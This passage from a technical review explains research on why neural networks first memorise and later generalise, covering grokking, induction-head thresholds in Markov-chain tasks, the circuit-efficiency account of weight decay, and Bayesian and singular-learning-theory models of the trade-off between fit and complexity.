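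Park and colleagues found that a weighted average of these four strategies reproduced the network's predictions almost exactly. With 64 training chains, single-state generalising had the largest weight at first, followed by pair-based generalising. After about 1,000 training steps, pair-based memorising slowly took over as the strategy with the largest weight. The weights were estimated using only sequences from the training chains, but they also predicted how performance on new chains would rise and fall.

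A network four times as wide needed 16 times as many chains before pair-based generalising appeared. The researchers concluded that a wider network develops the memorising strategies faster. But a wider network can also store more, so this result alone doesn't show whether speed or capacity caused the change.

Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, separated them in a simpler task. Their transformer had to label an item, either by remembering its label or by copying the label from a matching example in the input. In their simplified model, the copying circuit initially grows at a rate proportional to c/N, where N is the number of examples in the input and c is one minus the probability that the memorising circuit alone gives the correct label, averaged over items. As memorising improves, c falls and copying develops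 more slowly.

Whether capacity or speed determines the winner depends on the sum of c over the whole of training. If the sum is infinite, the network never finishes memorising and copying always forms eventually, so capacity determines the winner. If the sum is finite, copying forms only if it does so before memorising is complete, so speed determines the winner. Nguyen and Reddy measured finite sums for sets of 500 to 50,000 items. The sum grew as the number of items to the power 0.7, so they predicted that the number of items needed for copying to win would grow as N to the power 1.43, where N is the number of examples in the input. The measured exponent was 1.41, which means that doubling N multiplies the number of items needed by about 2.7.

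### The threshold near 94 chains

Gibson and colleagues used Park's task to directly change how quickly networks learned each strategy. All their networks began with single-state generalising. With few training chains, the networks then moved to single-state memorising and gradually to pair-based memorising. Above about 94 chains, they switched abruptly to pair-based generalising, which an induction head carried out.

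The induction head takes about the same time to form for any number of chains above the threshold, while memorising takes longer as the number grows. At about 94 chains, the two finish roughly together. The switch is abrupt because the head's two parts do little without each other. Early on, weak regularities in the data slowly strengthen both parts. For example, a chain is slightly more likely than chance to return to the state it has just left, which pushes the first layer to attend to the previous position. Once both parts have some strength, the loss drops sharply.

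The researchers trained 64 networks with different seeds on the same 94 chains. Most networks either formed an induction head early or still had none after 50,000 steps. The mixture model predicts this split because its feedback should amplify small initial differences. A capacity limit would not readily explain the split, because all 64 networks had the same architecture and the same chains to store.

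Gibson and colleagues then slowed the generalising circuit. They reduced the gradient on the first layer's attention to the previous position by a factor of ten, without changing what the network computes, and trained for ten times as many steps to compensate. The threshold roughly doubled. In a separate experiment, they sped up memorising by giving a late part of the network a label for the chain each sequence came from. This raised the threshold about tenfold. Checks at small and large numbers of chains showed that each intervention changed the timing of its target circuit and had little effect on the other.

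The first intervention isolates the effect of learning speed better than the second, because it only made one part learn more slowly and left the network, the data and the storage capacity unchanged. The second, identifying the chain for the network, also makes memorising more accurate, since the network no longer has to work out the source from the sequence. Some of the tenfold shift may therefore come from greater accuracy as well as faster learning.

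### The threshold near 7,000 chains

Above 94 chains, pair-based generalising takes the lead but does not necessarily keep it. Memorising continues slowly in the background and can eventually reach a lower training loss, because recognising a known chain takes fewer observations than estimating its probabilities from scratch. The time until it overtakes generalising increases steeply with the number of chains K, roughly as

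1/(7,000 − K)²

By this formula, the takeover takes four times as long with 5,250 chains as with 3,500. The predicted time becomes infinite at about 7,000 chains, which Gibson and colleagues use as their estimate of the second threshold. A separate estimate, based on the share of chains that networks memorise, gives about 5,000. Both figures are extrapolations, since no training run can show that a takeover would never happen.

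The researchers attribute this threshold to capacity. The memorising circuit condenses the sequence into a list of numbers that identifies the chain. A later component uses this list and the current state to compute probabilities for the next state. In a simplified model of the circuit, removing one layer from the later component lowered the threshold tenfold, whereas adding a layer to the component that encodes pairs of states made almost no difference. The main difficulty seems to be retrieving the probabilities for so many chains rather than telling the chains apart, in which case training for longer would not help.

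### When the first winner keeps its lead

The main objection to the speed account is that the first strategy to win is often replaced. In grokking, networks first memorise answers and later compute them. In Singh and colleagues' experiments, in-context learning gave way to CIWL. The leading strategy in Gibson's own networks also changed between the two thresholds.

Their results also fit the account poorly in another way. Given enough training, the networks always ended up using whichever reachable strategy had the lowest training loss. Below 94 chains, memorising was learned faster and also reached a lower loss. Between 94 and about 7,000 chains, generalising was learned faster, but memorising reached a lower loss and eventually won. Above about 7,000, the networks appear unable to memorise well enough for memorising to win. Learning speed determined which strategy the networks used for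 a long stretch of training, but none of them stayed permanently with a worse one, whereas the invented network in the six-round run did.

On this account, the strategy learned fastest leads first, but its speed determines the final winner only if it leaves too little error for its rival to learn from. This happened with the two crescents, where the horizontal coordinate alone brought the loss close to zero. It also happens in Nguyen and Reddy's model if memorising is complete before copying has formed, because c then falls to zero and copying stops developing. An induction head that predicts Markov chains leaves more error than a good memorising circuit would, so memorising can still grow.

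Weight decay can reverse an early win that would otherwise last. Once copying has won in Nguyen and Reddy's model, it multiplies the speed of memorising by e^(−w), where w is the strength of the copying circuit's contribution. At w = 5, memorising is about 150 times slower. The copying circuit keeps getting stronger and stays dominant unless weight decay is applied to w. In that case, memorising slowly removes the error that kept w large, so w shrinks towards zero and copying fades. Nguyen and Reddy saw the same decline in their full transformer when they applied stronger weight decay to the attention head than to the part of the network that memorises.

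## The strategy that needs the smallest weights wins in the end

In Nguyen and Reddy's networks, copying took an early lead, which it lost only because of weight decay. The efficiency account holds as a general rule that weight decay eventually favours the circuit that needs smaller weights to produce the same output, whichever circuit leads at first. Vikrant Varma, Rohin Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed this account to explain grokking in their 2023 paper, *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*.

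In the main task, modular addition, the network adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by 113, so 100 + 50 gives 37. There are 12,769 possible pairs, and the network trains on some of them. It can memorise the answers for those pairs, or it can use a trigonometric method that treats each number as a rotation and works for every pair.

### Two opposing pressures

A classifier produces a score for each label, and the standard loss, cross-entropy, depends on how far the correct label's score is ahead. With two labels and a lead of m, the loss on one example is log(1 + e^(−m)), which is 0.127 for a lead of 2, 0.018 for a lead of 4, and 0.0003 for a lead of 8. The answer is right in all three cases, but doubling the scores still lowers the loss. Gradient descent therefore keeps raising the scores even after the network answers every training case correctly, usually by enlarging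 the weights.

Weight decay opposes this growth. It acts like a penalty proportional to the squared norm, which is the sum of all the squared weights. Each circuit stops growing when the two pressures balance.

Suppose two circuits give the same correct answers, but one needs larger weights to do so. The loss pushes equally on the output of both, but the penalty is greater for the inefficient one. When the push and the penalty balance for the inefficient circuit, the efficient one keeps growing. Its growth raises the scores, which weakens the push from the loss. The penalty on the inefficient circuit then exceeds the push, so that circuit shrinks.

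How far the less efficient circuit shrinks depends on how output grows with the weights. In a simple network with κ layers, multiplying every weight by c multiplies the output by c^κ. If a circuit needs a norm of P to produce an output of strength 1, it needs P·w^(1/κ) for strength w, and its penalty is proportional to P²·w^(2/κ). Varma and colleagues proved that if κ is 2 or more, total loss is lowest when the less efficient circuit has zero strength. If κ is below 2, both circuits survive, with strengths proportional to P^(−2κ/(2−κ)).

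This example uses κ = 1.2, a generalising circuit with P = 1 and a memorising circuit with P = 2. The table shows the penalty for different ways of producing a total strength of 9.

| Memorising strength | Generalising strength | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0 | 155.8 |
| 4.5 | 4.5 | 61.3 |
| 1 | 8 | 36.0 |
| 0 | 9 | 38.9 |

The cheapest mixture makes the generalising circuit eight times as strong as the memorising one, although it is only twice as efficient.

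### Three conditions for grokking

The account requires a memorising circuit and a generalising circuit that is more efficient but takes longer to learn. To show that these conditions are enough, Varma and colleagues built a simulation in which each circuit is a fixed table of answers. The generalising table is right on all cases, while the memorising table is right on the training cases and confidently wrong on unseen ones. Training can change only the strength of each table.

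Each circuit's strength is the product of two numbers, w = w₁ × w₂, and gradient descent adjusts both. The gradient on w₁ is proportional to w₂ and vice versa, so a circuit whose numbers start small grows slowly at first and then speeds up. Both circuits start with w₁ at 0, but w₂ starts at 1 for the memorising circuit and at 0.005 for the generalising circuit. The first step moves w₁ in proportion to w₂, so each circuit's strength is then proportional to w₂², and the generalising circuit is 40,000 times weaker than the memorising one.

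| P (generalising, memorising) | Initial w₂ (generalising, memorising) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | 0.005, 1 | Grokking: the generalising circuit grows noticeably from about step 2,500 and replaces the other |
| 4, 2 | 0.005, 1 | The generalising circuit never grows, and the loss on unseen cases stays high |
| 1, 2 | 1, 1 | The loss on unseen cases falls along with the training loss, with no delay |

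The researchers did not simulate a network without a generalising circuit, where nothing could replace the memorised answers. The simulation shows that the three conditions can produce grokking, but it is not evidence that real networks meet them, because the researchers set the weight size each circuit needs and the starting values by hand.

### Why memorising costs more as the data grow

A generalising circuit already gives the right answer to a new training case, so it does not have to change. A memorising circuit has to store the new case, which takes larger weights. Memorising should therefore need smaller weights than generalising when there are very few cases, but larger weights when there are many. Varma and colleagues call the crossover point the critical dataset size.

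They checked this by training networks that contained, as far as possible, only one of the circuits. Random labels follow no rule, so a network trained on them can only memorise. To isolate the generalising circuit, they used large training sets and kept only networks in which the trigonometric method accounted for more than 95% of the output. The memorising networks needed larger weight norms to reach a given score as the training set grew, while the generalising networks did not. The results varied a lot with the random seed, and some memorising circuits were more efficient than the generalising ones.

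The critical size should not depend on the strength of weight decay, because doubling the weight decay doubles the penalty on both circuits and leaves the ratio between the penalties unchanged.

### Ungrokking and semi-grokking

If the strategy that needs the smallest weights wins in the end, a network that has learned to generalise should go back to memorising when its training set shrinks below the critical size. Varma and colleagues call this ungrokking. They trained networks on all the pairs until they answered every one correctly, then continued training on a small subset. The general method still gave the right answer for every pair in the subset, yet when the subset was small enough, accuracy on the other pairs fell to nearly zero. The fall came at a sharp threshold in subset size, and the curves for different strengths of weight decay almost coincided. Networks also ungrokked on many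 of nine further tasks, mostly at a threshold that did not depend on weight decay.

This is the best evidence for the efficiency account. The researchers predicted a behaviour that nobody had reported, and nothing in the training examples contradicted the solution the network lost. Forgetting in neural networks usually follows training on new material, but here the researchers had only removed examples.

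Near the critical dataset size, the two circuits need weights of about the same size, so a network might end with a mixture of both. Its accuracy on unseen pairs would then rise late in training, but only partway, which the researchers call semi-grokking. They trained 200 networks, ten seeds at each of 20 dataset sizes between 1,500 and 2,050 pairs. At least six ended in this state, including one with 83% accuracy on unseen pairs. Others stayed at middling accuracy for millions of passes through the data before generalising fully. Semi-grokking was possible under the theory but not required by it, so it is weaker evidence for the theory than ungrokking.

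The critical size is also less definite than the name suggests, and Varma and colleagues themselves call it an oversimplified concept. One network trained from scratch reached about 70% accuracy with roughly 2,000 pairs, but networks that had already generalised fell to 70% only with 800 to 1,000 pairs. At small dataset sizes, networks that started from the generalising solution also reached a lower training loss than those that started from random weights, so training from scratch evidently does not always find the lowest-loss solution.

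Stronger weight decay shortens the time to grokking. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) fitted a formula to 297 runs that grokked and found that this time is proportional to the strength of weight decay to the power −0.64, so ten times as much decay shortens it by a factor of about 4.4. Too much decay prevents learning altogether. In *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026), a network with 12,000 parameters (adjustable weights) was trained to add modulo 10. It grokked in 20% of runs without weight decay, 27% at a strength of 0.01, 90% at 0.1, and none at 1.0.

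### Which solution comes first

The 2023 experiments tested the weight sizes that each strategy needs much more thoroughly than the speed at which networks learn it. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, measured how long small transformers take to memorise and to generalise, and asked whether the two times predict where grokking begins. The transformers trained on modular division, using half of the p(p − 1) possible pairs for each of ten prime moduli p from 97 to 139.

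The memorising time is the number of epochs, or passes through the data, that a network needs to fit 99% of a set of random labels. This set contains as much information as the division problems would if their labels were random. The generalising time is the number of epochs until the network solves 99% of unseen division problems. This measure is less clean because the network may also be memorising during that time. Song and Ye trained each combination of model size and prime with ten seeds. They placed the start of grokking at the smallest model that, with all ten seeds, fitted its training cases before it generalised.

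Small models generalised without delay, even when they had more than enough capacity to memorise the data. As models grew, memorising sped up more than generalising did, and the delay, called grokking, appeared near the size at which memorising became the faster of the two. Across the ten primes, the rank correlation between this crossover size and the size at which grokking began was 0.988. But grokking typically began in models about 32% smaller than the crossover, so the crossover size predicts the trend well but usually overestimates where grokking begins.

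Song and Ye summarised their measurements in two formulas, where N is the number of parameters:

generalising time ≈ 8.02 × 10⁸ × p^(−0.452) × N^(−1.11)

memorising time ≈ 2.94 × e^(15.5f)

Here f is the information in the random labels divided by the model's storage capacity, at about 0.785 bits per parameter. For p = 113, the formulas give roughly these times:

| Parameters | Epochs to memorise | Epochs to generalise | Faster |
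|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 212 | 124 | Generalising |
| 300,000 | 51 | 79 | Memorising |
| 1 million | 7 | 21 | Memorising |
| 10 million | 3 | 2 | Generalising |

Memorising time cannot fall below about three epochs in this formula, while generalising time keeps falling, so very large models generalise first again. Memorising is faster only within a range of model sizes. A larger prime means more data to memorise, and the range narrows until it disappears at a prime of about 168 (95% interval 149 to 193). For p = 197 and a million parameters, the formulas give 54 epochs to memorise and 16 to generalise.

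Song and Ye checked this by training networks on larger primes than they had used for the fit. At 193, 197 and 199, no model size they tried grokked in all ten seeds. But five cases at 173, 181 and 191 did, and 30 of the 190 runs at 199 still generalised after a delay. Consistent grokking becomes rarer as predicted, but 168 is not a sharp limit.

A network memorises first if it learns to memorise faster than it learns to generalise, but whether it keeps memorising depends on which strategy is more efficient, meaning that it needs smaller weights. With too little data, memorising is more efficient and the network never generalises. With more data, it memorises first and generalises later. With still more, it generalises from the start. Song and Ye did not measure efficiency, so their results support only the claim about speed.

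The account also extends the pattern in Gibson and colleagues' networks, which eventually adopted the reachable strategy with the lowest training loss. In modular arithmetic, both strategies can fit the training cases perfectly, so the penalty on the weights determines which one wins.

### Grokking without weight decay

Networks sometimes grok without weight decay, which Varma and colleagues call the biggest limitation of their explanation. In *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (2023), Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues trained a two-layer network on modular addition with plain gradient descent and no weight decay, and it grokked while its weight norm rose. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) also reports generalisation in modular arithmetic with a steadily rising norm and no weight decay.

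Kumar and colleagues attribute the delay in grokking to a change in how the network learns. In the lazy regime, the weights barely move from their starting values. The network fits the data by recombining the features its random starting weights provide, which often work poorly on unseen cases. In the rich regime, the network learns new features. Grokking occurs when a network first fits its training cases lazily and learns useful features only later.

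Multiplying a network's output by a larger number, α, makes the network lazier, meaning that smaller changes to its weights are enough to fit the data. By changing only α, Kumar and colleagues could lengthen or remove the delay between memorising and generalising, both on handwritten digits and in a one-layer transformer that learned modular addition. They accept that there are two kinds of solution and that the memorising one comes first, but they reject efficiency as the cause of the switch because their generalising solutions had larger weight norms than the networks had at the start.

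The rising norm shows that grokking does not need weight decay, but it is weaker evidence about how efficient each circuit is. The total norm includes random starting weights that neither circuit uses, and without weight decay nothing removes them. Kumar and colleagues did not measure how much weight each circuit needed for a given output.

In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) argue that most networks do need weight decay to grok because of a rounding error. To turn scores into probabilities, a classifier exponentiates them and divides each result by the sum of the results. In the usual 32-bit arithmetic, adding less than about one eight-millionth to 1 leaves it at 1. Once the correct label's score is about 16 points ahead, the other labels are therefore too small to change the sum. The computed loss and the gradient on the correct label's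 score are then exactly zero. A network that keeps raising its scores can reach this point before it has learned to generalise.

Prieto and colleagues replaced the exponential with a function that grows more slowly. Networks that had been stuck at chance on unseen cases then grokked without weight decay, although their norms rose substantially. In another experiment, they removed the part of each update that merely scales the weights up or down, and the networks generalised without an initial period of memorising. They conclude that weight decay helps mainly by preventing rounding errors and useless scaling. They also suggest that this supplies what was missing from the lazy-to-rich explanation, since a network whose gradient has vanished cannot leave the lazy regime.

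### What remains of the efficiency account

Varma and colleagues anticipated the objection by suggesting that gradient descent itself mildly favours efficient circuits and that weight decay adds to this effect. This would explain why grokking can still happen without weight decay, only more slowly. A proof cited by Prieto and colleagues supports the idea. It shows that in a broad class of networks, gradient descent on cross-entropy keeps increasing the correct answer's lead in score relative to the size of the weights, even after every training answer is right, which is close to a preference for efficiency. Rounding errors would cut this process short, and removing them would let it continue. The experiment in which Prieto and colleagues removed the scaling also fits, because a network that cannot lower its loss by enlarging its weights has to get more from weights of the same size.

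Weight decay can also move a network out of the lazy regime. In *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025) proved that training with very weak decay of strength λ has two phases. The network first fits the data almost as if there were no decay. After a time of order 1/λ, it drifts towards solutions that fit equally well but have smaller norms. The proof doesn't cover classifiers that can separate their training data perfectly, which includes the usual grokking experiments, and a smaller norm doesn't guarantee better answers on unseen cases. An experiment by Kumar and colleagues also suggests that weight decay has this effect. Raising it from 1 to 5 removed the delay before their transformer generalized, and making the network lazier brought the delay back.

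If efficiency matters, one circuit can replace another without the total norm falling. Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* by rescaling the weights after every step to keep the norm fixed. Their networks grokked at every norm in the main range they tested, from 15% below to 15% above the norm at which grokking normally occurred. A norm 10% higher roughly doubled the time before grokking. Rescaling the weights only once had little effect, because the norm soon returned to its usual course. The norm therefore affects when these networks generalise, but they don't need a particular norm to do so. This relation changes in networks with layer normalisation, a common component that makes the output less sensitive to the size of the weights.

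Neither lazy training nor rounding errors can explain ungrokking, in which a network that has learned good features and still fits every training case returns to memorising. A difference in the size of the weights each strategy needs can explain it. Efficiency therefore remains the best explanation of which strategy survives under weight decay, though lazy training and rounding errors explain much of the delay before the network generalises.

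It is less clear how far this extends beyond arithmetic. Varma and colleagues point out that efficiency is harder to define when no single circuit fits all the training data, as in language modelling, though researchers have since compared the efficiency of solutions in fine-tuned language models. A preference for small weights also doesn't guarantee that the network learns the intended solution, because a shortcut can need smaller weights.

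## Training weighs fit against complexity

Efficiency can decide between strategies that fit the training cases equally well, but often one fits better. A transformer that has memorised its training urns predicts balls from those urns better than one that only counts colours, yet many networks count first and memorise later. According to the evidence account, a simple strategy leads early in training, and a more complex one overtakes it once there is enough data for its better fit to outweigh its complexity.

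Wurgaft and colleagues base the account on rational analysis, an approach the psychologist John Anderson introduced to cognitive science. It involves working out the best possible behaviour given a learner's goal, surroundings and limits, then comparing the learner's actual behaviour with it, without examining the learner's inner workings. For a network, the goal is a low training loss, the surroundings are the training data, and the limits come from two assumptions about how networks learn.

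### Two predictors and three kinds of task

In each experiment, the training data come from a fixed set of D tasks drawn at random from a wider distribution. The memorising predictor, M, starts with a prior (the probabilities assigned before seeing any evidence) in which only those D tasks are possible. The prior of the generalising predictor, G, covers the whole distribution. Both then use Bayes' rule to update on the input sequence.

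The urns were one of three settings. In linear regression, each task is a hidden list of coefficients w. The input shows pairs of x and y, where y is w·x plus noise, and the network predicts y for a new x. M averages the training tasks, giving more weight to those that explain the pairs well. G is ridge regression, a least-squares fit with a penalty on large coefficients. In classification, the input shows noisy items with labels, followed by an unlabeled noisy copy of one of them. M compares this copy with the D items seen in training, while G compares it with the items in the input and copies the label of the closest ones.

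Wurgaft and colleagues model the network's output as a mixture:

output = p·M + (1 − p)·G

Here p is the posterior probability of the memorising predictor after N steps of training. Training changes p, and the input sequence changes what M and G predict.

### Deriving the odds

An ideal Bayesian learner scores each predictor Q by adding the logarithm of its prior probability to the log-probability it gives the data. If Q has an average loss of L_Q per example, then after n examples

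log P(Q | data) = −n·L_Q + log P(Q) + constant

The first assumption concerns n. Networks learn less from each example than an ideal learner would, and the gap widens as training goes on. Their loss typically falls as a power law, exceeding its final level by A/N^α after N steps, where A is a constant and α is between 0 and 1. The sum of this excess over N steps grows as N^(1−α). Wurgaft and colleagues therefore replace n with an effective number of examples, γN^(1−α), where γ is a constant. At α = 0.5, training for four times as many steps only doubles the effective number of examples.

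The second assumption is that networks are biased towards simple programs. The prior probability of Q is proportional to 2^(−K(Q)^β), where K(Q) is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes Q. With β = 1, each extra bit halves the probability. A smaller β reduces the penalty for longer programs.

Subtracting the score of G from the score of M gives the log-odds:

η = log(p/(1 − p)) = γN^(1−α)·ΔL − C

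ΔL is G's average loss on the training tasks minus M's, so it is positive when memorising fits better. The complexity term C is (K(M)^β − K(G)^β) × log 2. The log-odds η correspond to a probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−η)).

The derivation is less rigorous than it looks. γ contains the predictor's loss, which differs between M and G and changes with the number of tasks, but the model treats γ as a single constant. The formula is better seen as a well-motivated guess, to be judged by how well it fits the data.

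No general method can compute the length of the shortest program, so Wurgaft and colleagues estimate it by compression. They take the Python code for each predictor, remove the comments, add any stored numbers it needs, and compress everything with four standard programs. The smallest compressed size is their estimate. M needs a table of all the training tasks, so its complexity grows with D, while G needs no table and its complexity stays constant.

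### When memorising takes over

The two predictors have equal weight when η = 0. Solving for N gives the crossover time:

N* = [C/(γΔL)]^(1/(1−α))

If α = 0.5, γ = 1, C = 10 and ΔL = 0.1, then C/(γΔL) is 100, the exponent is 2, and the crossover comes after 10,000 steps. Halving ΔL to 0.05 doubles the ratio to 200, and the crossover comes after 40,000 steps. The table shows p in both cases.

| Training steps | Weight on memorising, ΔL = 0.1 | Weight on memorising, ΔL = 0.05 |
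|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 0.7% | under 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 50% | 0.7% |
| 22,500 | 99.3% | 8% |
| 40,000 | over 99.9% | 50% |
| 90,000 | over 99.9% | 99.3% |

Adding training tasks delays the crossover in two ways. M needs a longer table, and the gap in loss narrows because a larger sample of tasks more closely resembles the distribution it came from. If C doubles to 20 and ΔL halves to 0.05, the crossover moves from 10,000 steps to 160,000. With enough tasks, a network can therefore generalise for any practical length of training.

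### How well the formula fits

Wurgaft and colleagues tested the model on 72 grids of results. Each grid covered one combination of setting, network width, input length and task dimension, with 11 training runs that used different numbers of tasks, from 4 to 4,096. They fitted three numbers per grid, α, β and γ, using 80% of its points and keeping the rest for checking. The model's predictions were close to the transformers' outputs in all three settings. Averaged across grids, R² was 0.97 for linear regression, agreement was 0.92 for classification, and rank correlation was 0.97 for the urns. Park and colleagues had also described networks as weighted averages of strategies, but they fitted new weights at every point, which would take more than 900 numbers for many of these grids.

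The fit excludes the start of training, when neither predictor describes the network. At N = 0 the formula puts nearly all the weight on the simpler predictor, which would mean an untrained network generalises perfectly. The researchers chose the fit's starting point by a rule of thumb, based on when some mixture of M and G first came close to the network's output.

Wurgaft and colleagues made another adjustment that is harder to defend: in three classification conditions, they multiplied the size of the generalising code by five. When there were few tasks, the compressed code for M and G was about the same size, and the two predictors had similar losses. The formula therefore gave no strong preference, but the transformers clearly memorised, and the multiplier was added to make the formula fit. Storing a few items is evidently much easier for a transformer than comparing and copying, and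 the length of a Python program doesn't capture that difference.

The crossover times are a stronger test than the overall fit because the formula predicts specifically how they grow. In the urn task, the crossover time grew faster than the number of urns, as predicted. With 256 and 512 urns, which took millions of steps, memorising advanced more slowly than predicted. These runs also used a learning rate that fell during training. The formula predicts that networks move all the way to M, but at a constant learning rate many stopped at a mixture. Lowering the rate helped, but not reliably. In linear regression, it worked after a 500-step learning-rate warm-up but failed after a 5,000-step one.

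Wider networks memorised more. The model reproduces this with a smaller β, which fell exponentially as the feed-forward layers widened. Wurgaft and colleagues suggest that larger networks penalise complexity less. But they fitted β to each network's behaviour, so its fall doesn't show why wider networks memorise more. Faster memorising or greater storage capacity could also lower the fitted β.

### Free energy and the local learning coefficient

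Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) describe a similar trade-off in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, but they measure complexity in the network's own weights. They use singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models in which many settings of the weights give the same function.

Imagine a Bayesian learner that assigns a probability to every possible setting of the weights. A solution is then a region of weight space, and its probability depends both on how well its weights fit and on how many of them there are. After n examples, only weights with a loss within about 1/n of the region's minimum L still count for much. The volume of that set shrinks roughly as n^(−λ), so the region's probability is proportional to e^(−nL) × n^(−λ). The negative logarithm of this is the free energy:

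F = nL + λ log n

The learner favors the region with the lowest free energy. The exponent λ, called the local learning coefficient, measures how quickly the set of good weights shrinks as the error tolerance tightens.

For example, if a model has two weights and its loss is w₁² + w₂², the weights with a loss below ε form a disc whose area is proportional to ε, so λ = 1. If the loss is w₁² alone, the second weight can take any value, and the weights with a loss below ε form a strip whose width is proportional to √ε, so λ = 1/2. Reducing ε to a quarter of its value leaves a quarter of the disc's area but half of the strip's. A solution that leaves many weights free in this way has a low λ and counts as simple, however many weights the network has.

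Suppose a complex solution has a lower loss than a simple one by ΔL and a higher coefficient by Δλ. It takes over when

n/log n = Δλ/ΔL

With invented values of Δλ = 50 and ΔL = 0.1, this happens at about 4,200 examples. Halving ΔL raises the number to about 9,100, slightly more than double, whereas in the earlier formula with α = 0.5 the delay quadrupled. The difference arises because this learner fully uses every example, while the penalty for complexity grows slowly as the data accumulate.

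### From ridge regression to memorised tasks

Carroll and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on linear regression with between 1 and 32,768 tasks, plus one network that saw a fresh task every time. Networks trained on up to 128 tasks ended close to the memorising predictor, those trained on 362 or more ended close to ridge regression, and those trained on 182 or 256 ended somewhere between the two. For networks trained on 16 to 128 tasks, the error on new tasks first fell towards that of ridge regression, then rose again as the networks specialised.

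To follow the networks' paths, the researchers recorded each network's predictions on the same 512 sequences throughout training and extracted the two main directions in which the predictions varied. The second direction tracked the difference between memorising and ridge regression, although the method had no information about either predictor. With few tasks, the networks went straight to memorising. As the number of tasks grew, their paths bent increasingly towards ridge regression on the way.

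The free energy can explain each range. With very few tasks, memorising should have a lower loss and a lower λ than ridge regression, so it leads from the start. With more tasks, memorising still has a lower loss but has a higher λ, so ridge regression leads at first and memorising overtakes it later. With very many tasks, memorising is much more complex and fits only slightly better, so it would overtake ridge regression too late in training to see.

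To check this, Carroll and colleagues estimated λ by sampling weights near each trained network and measuring how much the loss rose on average. As the explanation requires, the estimate for memorising networks increased with the number of tasks and passed the value for ridge regression at about the point where ridge regression began to appear as a temporary phase. Above 32 tasks, however, the estimate levelled off when it should have kept rising. The researchers suspect their networks had only partly memorised the tasks.

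The same trade-off does not explain grokking. If memorising and computing fit the training cases equally well, the simpler solution has the lower free energy for any amount of data, so it should lead from the beginning. Carroll and colleagues point out that smaller terms left out of the formula could explain why the complex solution leads early, but they don't work this out.

### Two ways to measure complexity

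Researchers can calculate the compression estimate before training anything, which is how Wurgaft and colleagues arrive at numerical predictions. Its weakness is that a short Python program may be hard for a transformer to implement, and a long one may be easy. The local learning coefficient reflects what is simple for the particular network, but it is defined only for actual weights. Carroll and colleagues therefore could not calculate it for the ideal predictors and used trained networks as stand-ins, so their test is qualitative.

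The coefficient λ also measures description length, in a language set by the network's architecture instead of Python. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) considers a sender who transmits data by first describing a model and then using it to encode the data. The paper proves that, with a suitable code, not knowing the true distribution in advance adds λ log n to the length of the message, apart from smaller terms. In this code, a model gets a short description if many settings of the weights produce it. The proof assumes independent examples and a network that can represent the true distribution exactly.

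Urdshals and colleagues also compared λ with compressibility in the Pythia language models, which have up to 6.9 billion parameters. Models with a higher estimated λ could be compressed less before their loss rose by a set amount. When the researchers compressed the models by storing each weight with fewer bits, the relation was nearly linear over much of training. This supports using λ as a measure of complexity in large networks, but it doesn't show that the size of a Python file is a good substitute.

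### What a network can and cannot memorise

On either version of the account, memorising should eventually win with any finite number of tasks, because the ideal memorising predictor always fits the training data at least slightly better. Researchers disagree about whether real networks behave this way. Allan Raventós and colleagues, who introduced the regression task in 2023, concluded that above a certain number of tasks, further training only brings a network closer to ridge regression. Wurgaft and colleagues found that networks trained on 256 or 512 tasks moved closer to both predictors during training, but faster towards the memorising one, and they expect the memorising predictor to become the closer match if training goes on long enough. Carroll and colleagues never saw a network move away from ridge regression when the number of tasks was above their threshold, and they list limited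 capacity and too little training among the possible reasons.

In the Markov chain task, Gibson and colleagues favour limited capacity as the explanation for the threshold near 7,000 chains, and they attribute the lower threshold to learning speed. In their simplified memorising circuit, the threshold grew roughly exponentially with the length of the list of numbers that identifies a chain, until the list was long enough to hold the whole table of probabilities. The log-odds formula does not include a capacity limit, because M is defined as a perfect predictor whatever the size of the network. One could instead calculate ΔL from the best memorising circuit the network can build. Beyond that circuit's capacity, ΔL would be zero or negative and the crossover would never happen. But this would require knowing the circuit, which a rational analysis is meant to avoid.

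### Predictors chosen in advance

In both versions of the account, the researchers also chose beforehand which solutions to compare. Wurgaft and colleagues reply that in their settings, other candidates, such as always predicting the average, describe the networks poorly after a short time. They expect the model to extend easily to the four strategies in the Markov chain task, though they did not fit it to that task.

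A network's predictions can also match those of a predictor based on different assumptions. Suppose the evidence shows only that two coefficients add up to about 1. One learner might conclude that each is about 0.5, and another that one is 1 and the other 0, with either equally likely to be the 1. Their average estimates are identical. *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* (Aswadi, Ma and Wei, 2026) uses an example of this kind to argue that comparing predictions can't establish which posterior a network has learned.

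Their alternative is to let the network continue a sequence with its own predictions and then estimate the task from the completed sequence. Repeating this many times gives a spread of estimates, which serves as the network's implicit posterior. Starting from an empty input gives its prior. When they applied this to urns, linear regression and Markov chains, the posterior in all three moved from memorising to generalising as the number of tasks grew, and at intermediate numbers of tasks it moved from generalising to memorising during training. The main pattern is therefore not a by-product of comparing predictions.

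The match failed in one important case, a network trained on eight regression tasks. Its posterior was close to the memorising one for inputs from those tasks, but matched neither reference for inputs from new tasks. Aswadi and colleagues cannot tell whether the network departs from both or their method fails there, since the method relies on conditions they could not verify for a trained network. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted their model only to sequences from the training tasks, so its accuracy on those sequences does not settle what happens on new tasks.

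### Does the trade-off describe a mechanism?

Gradient descent follows one path through weight space, whereas a Bayesian learner compares the probabilities of whole regions. Carroll and colleagues accept this and claim only that loss and λ are central to some similar principle that nobody has yet worked out. Wurgaft and colleagues also don't explain how gradient descent would make the trade-off. They regard the model's predictive power as support for it and conclude that in-context learning is approximately Bayesian, given the two assumptions.

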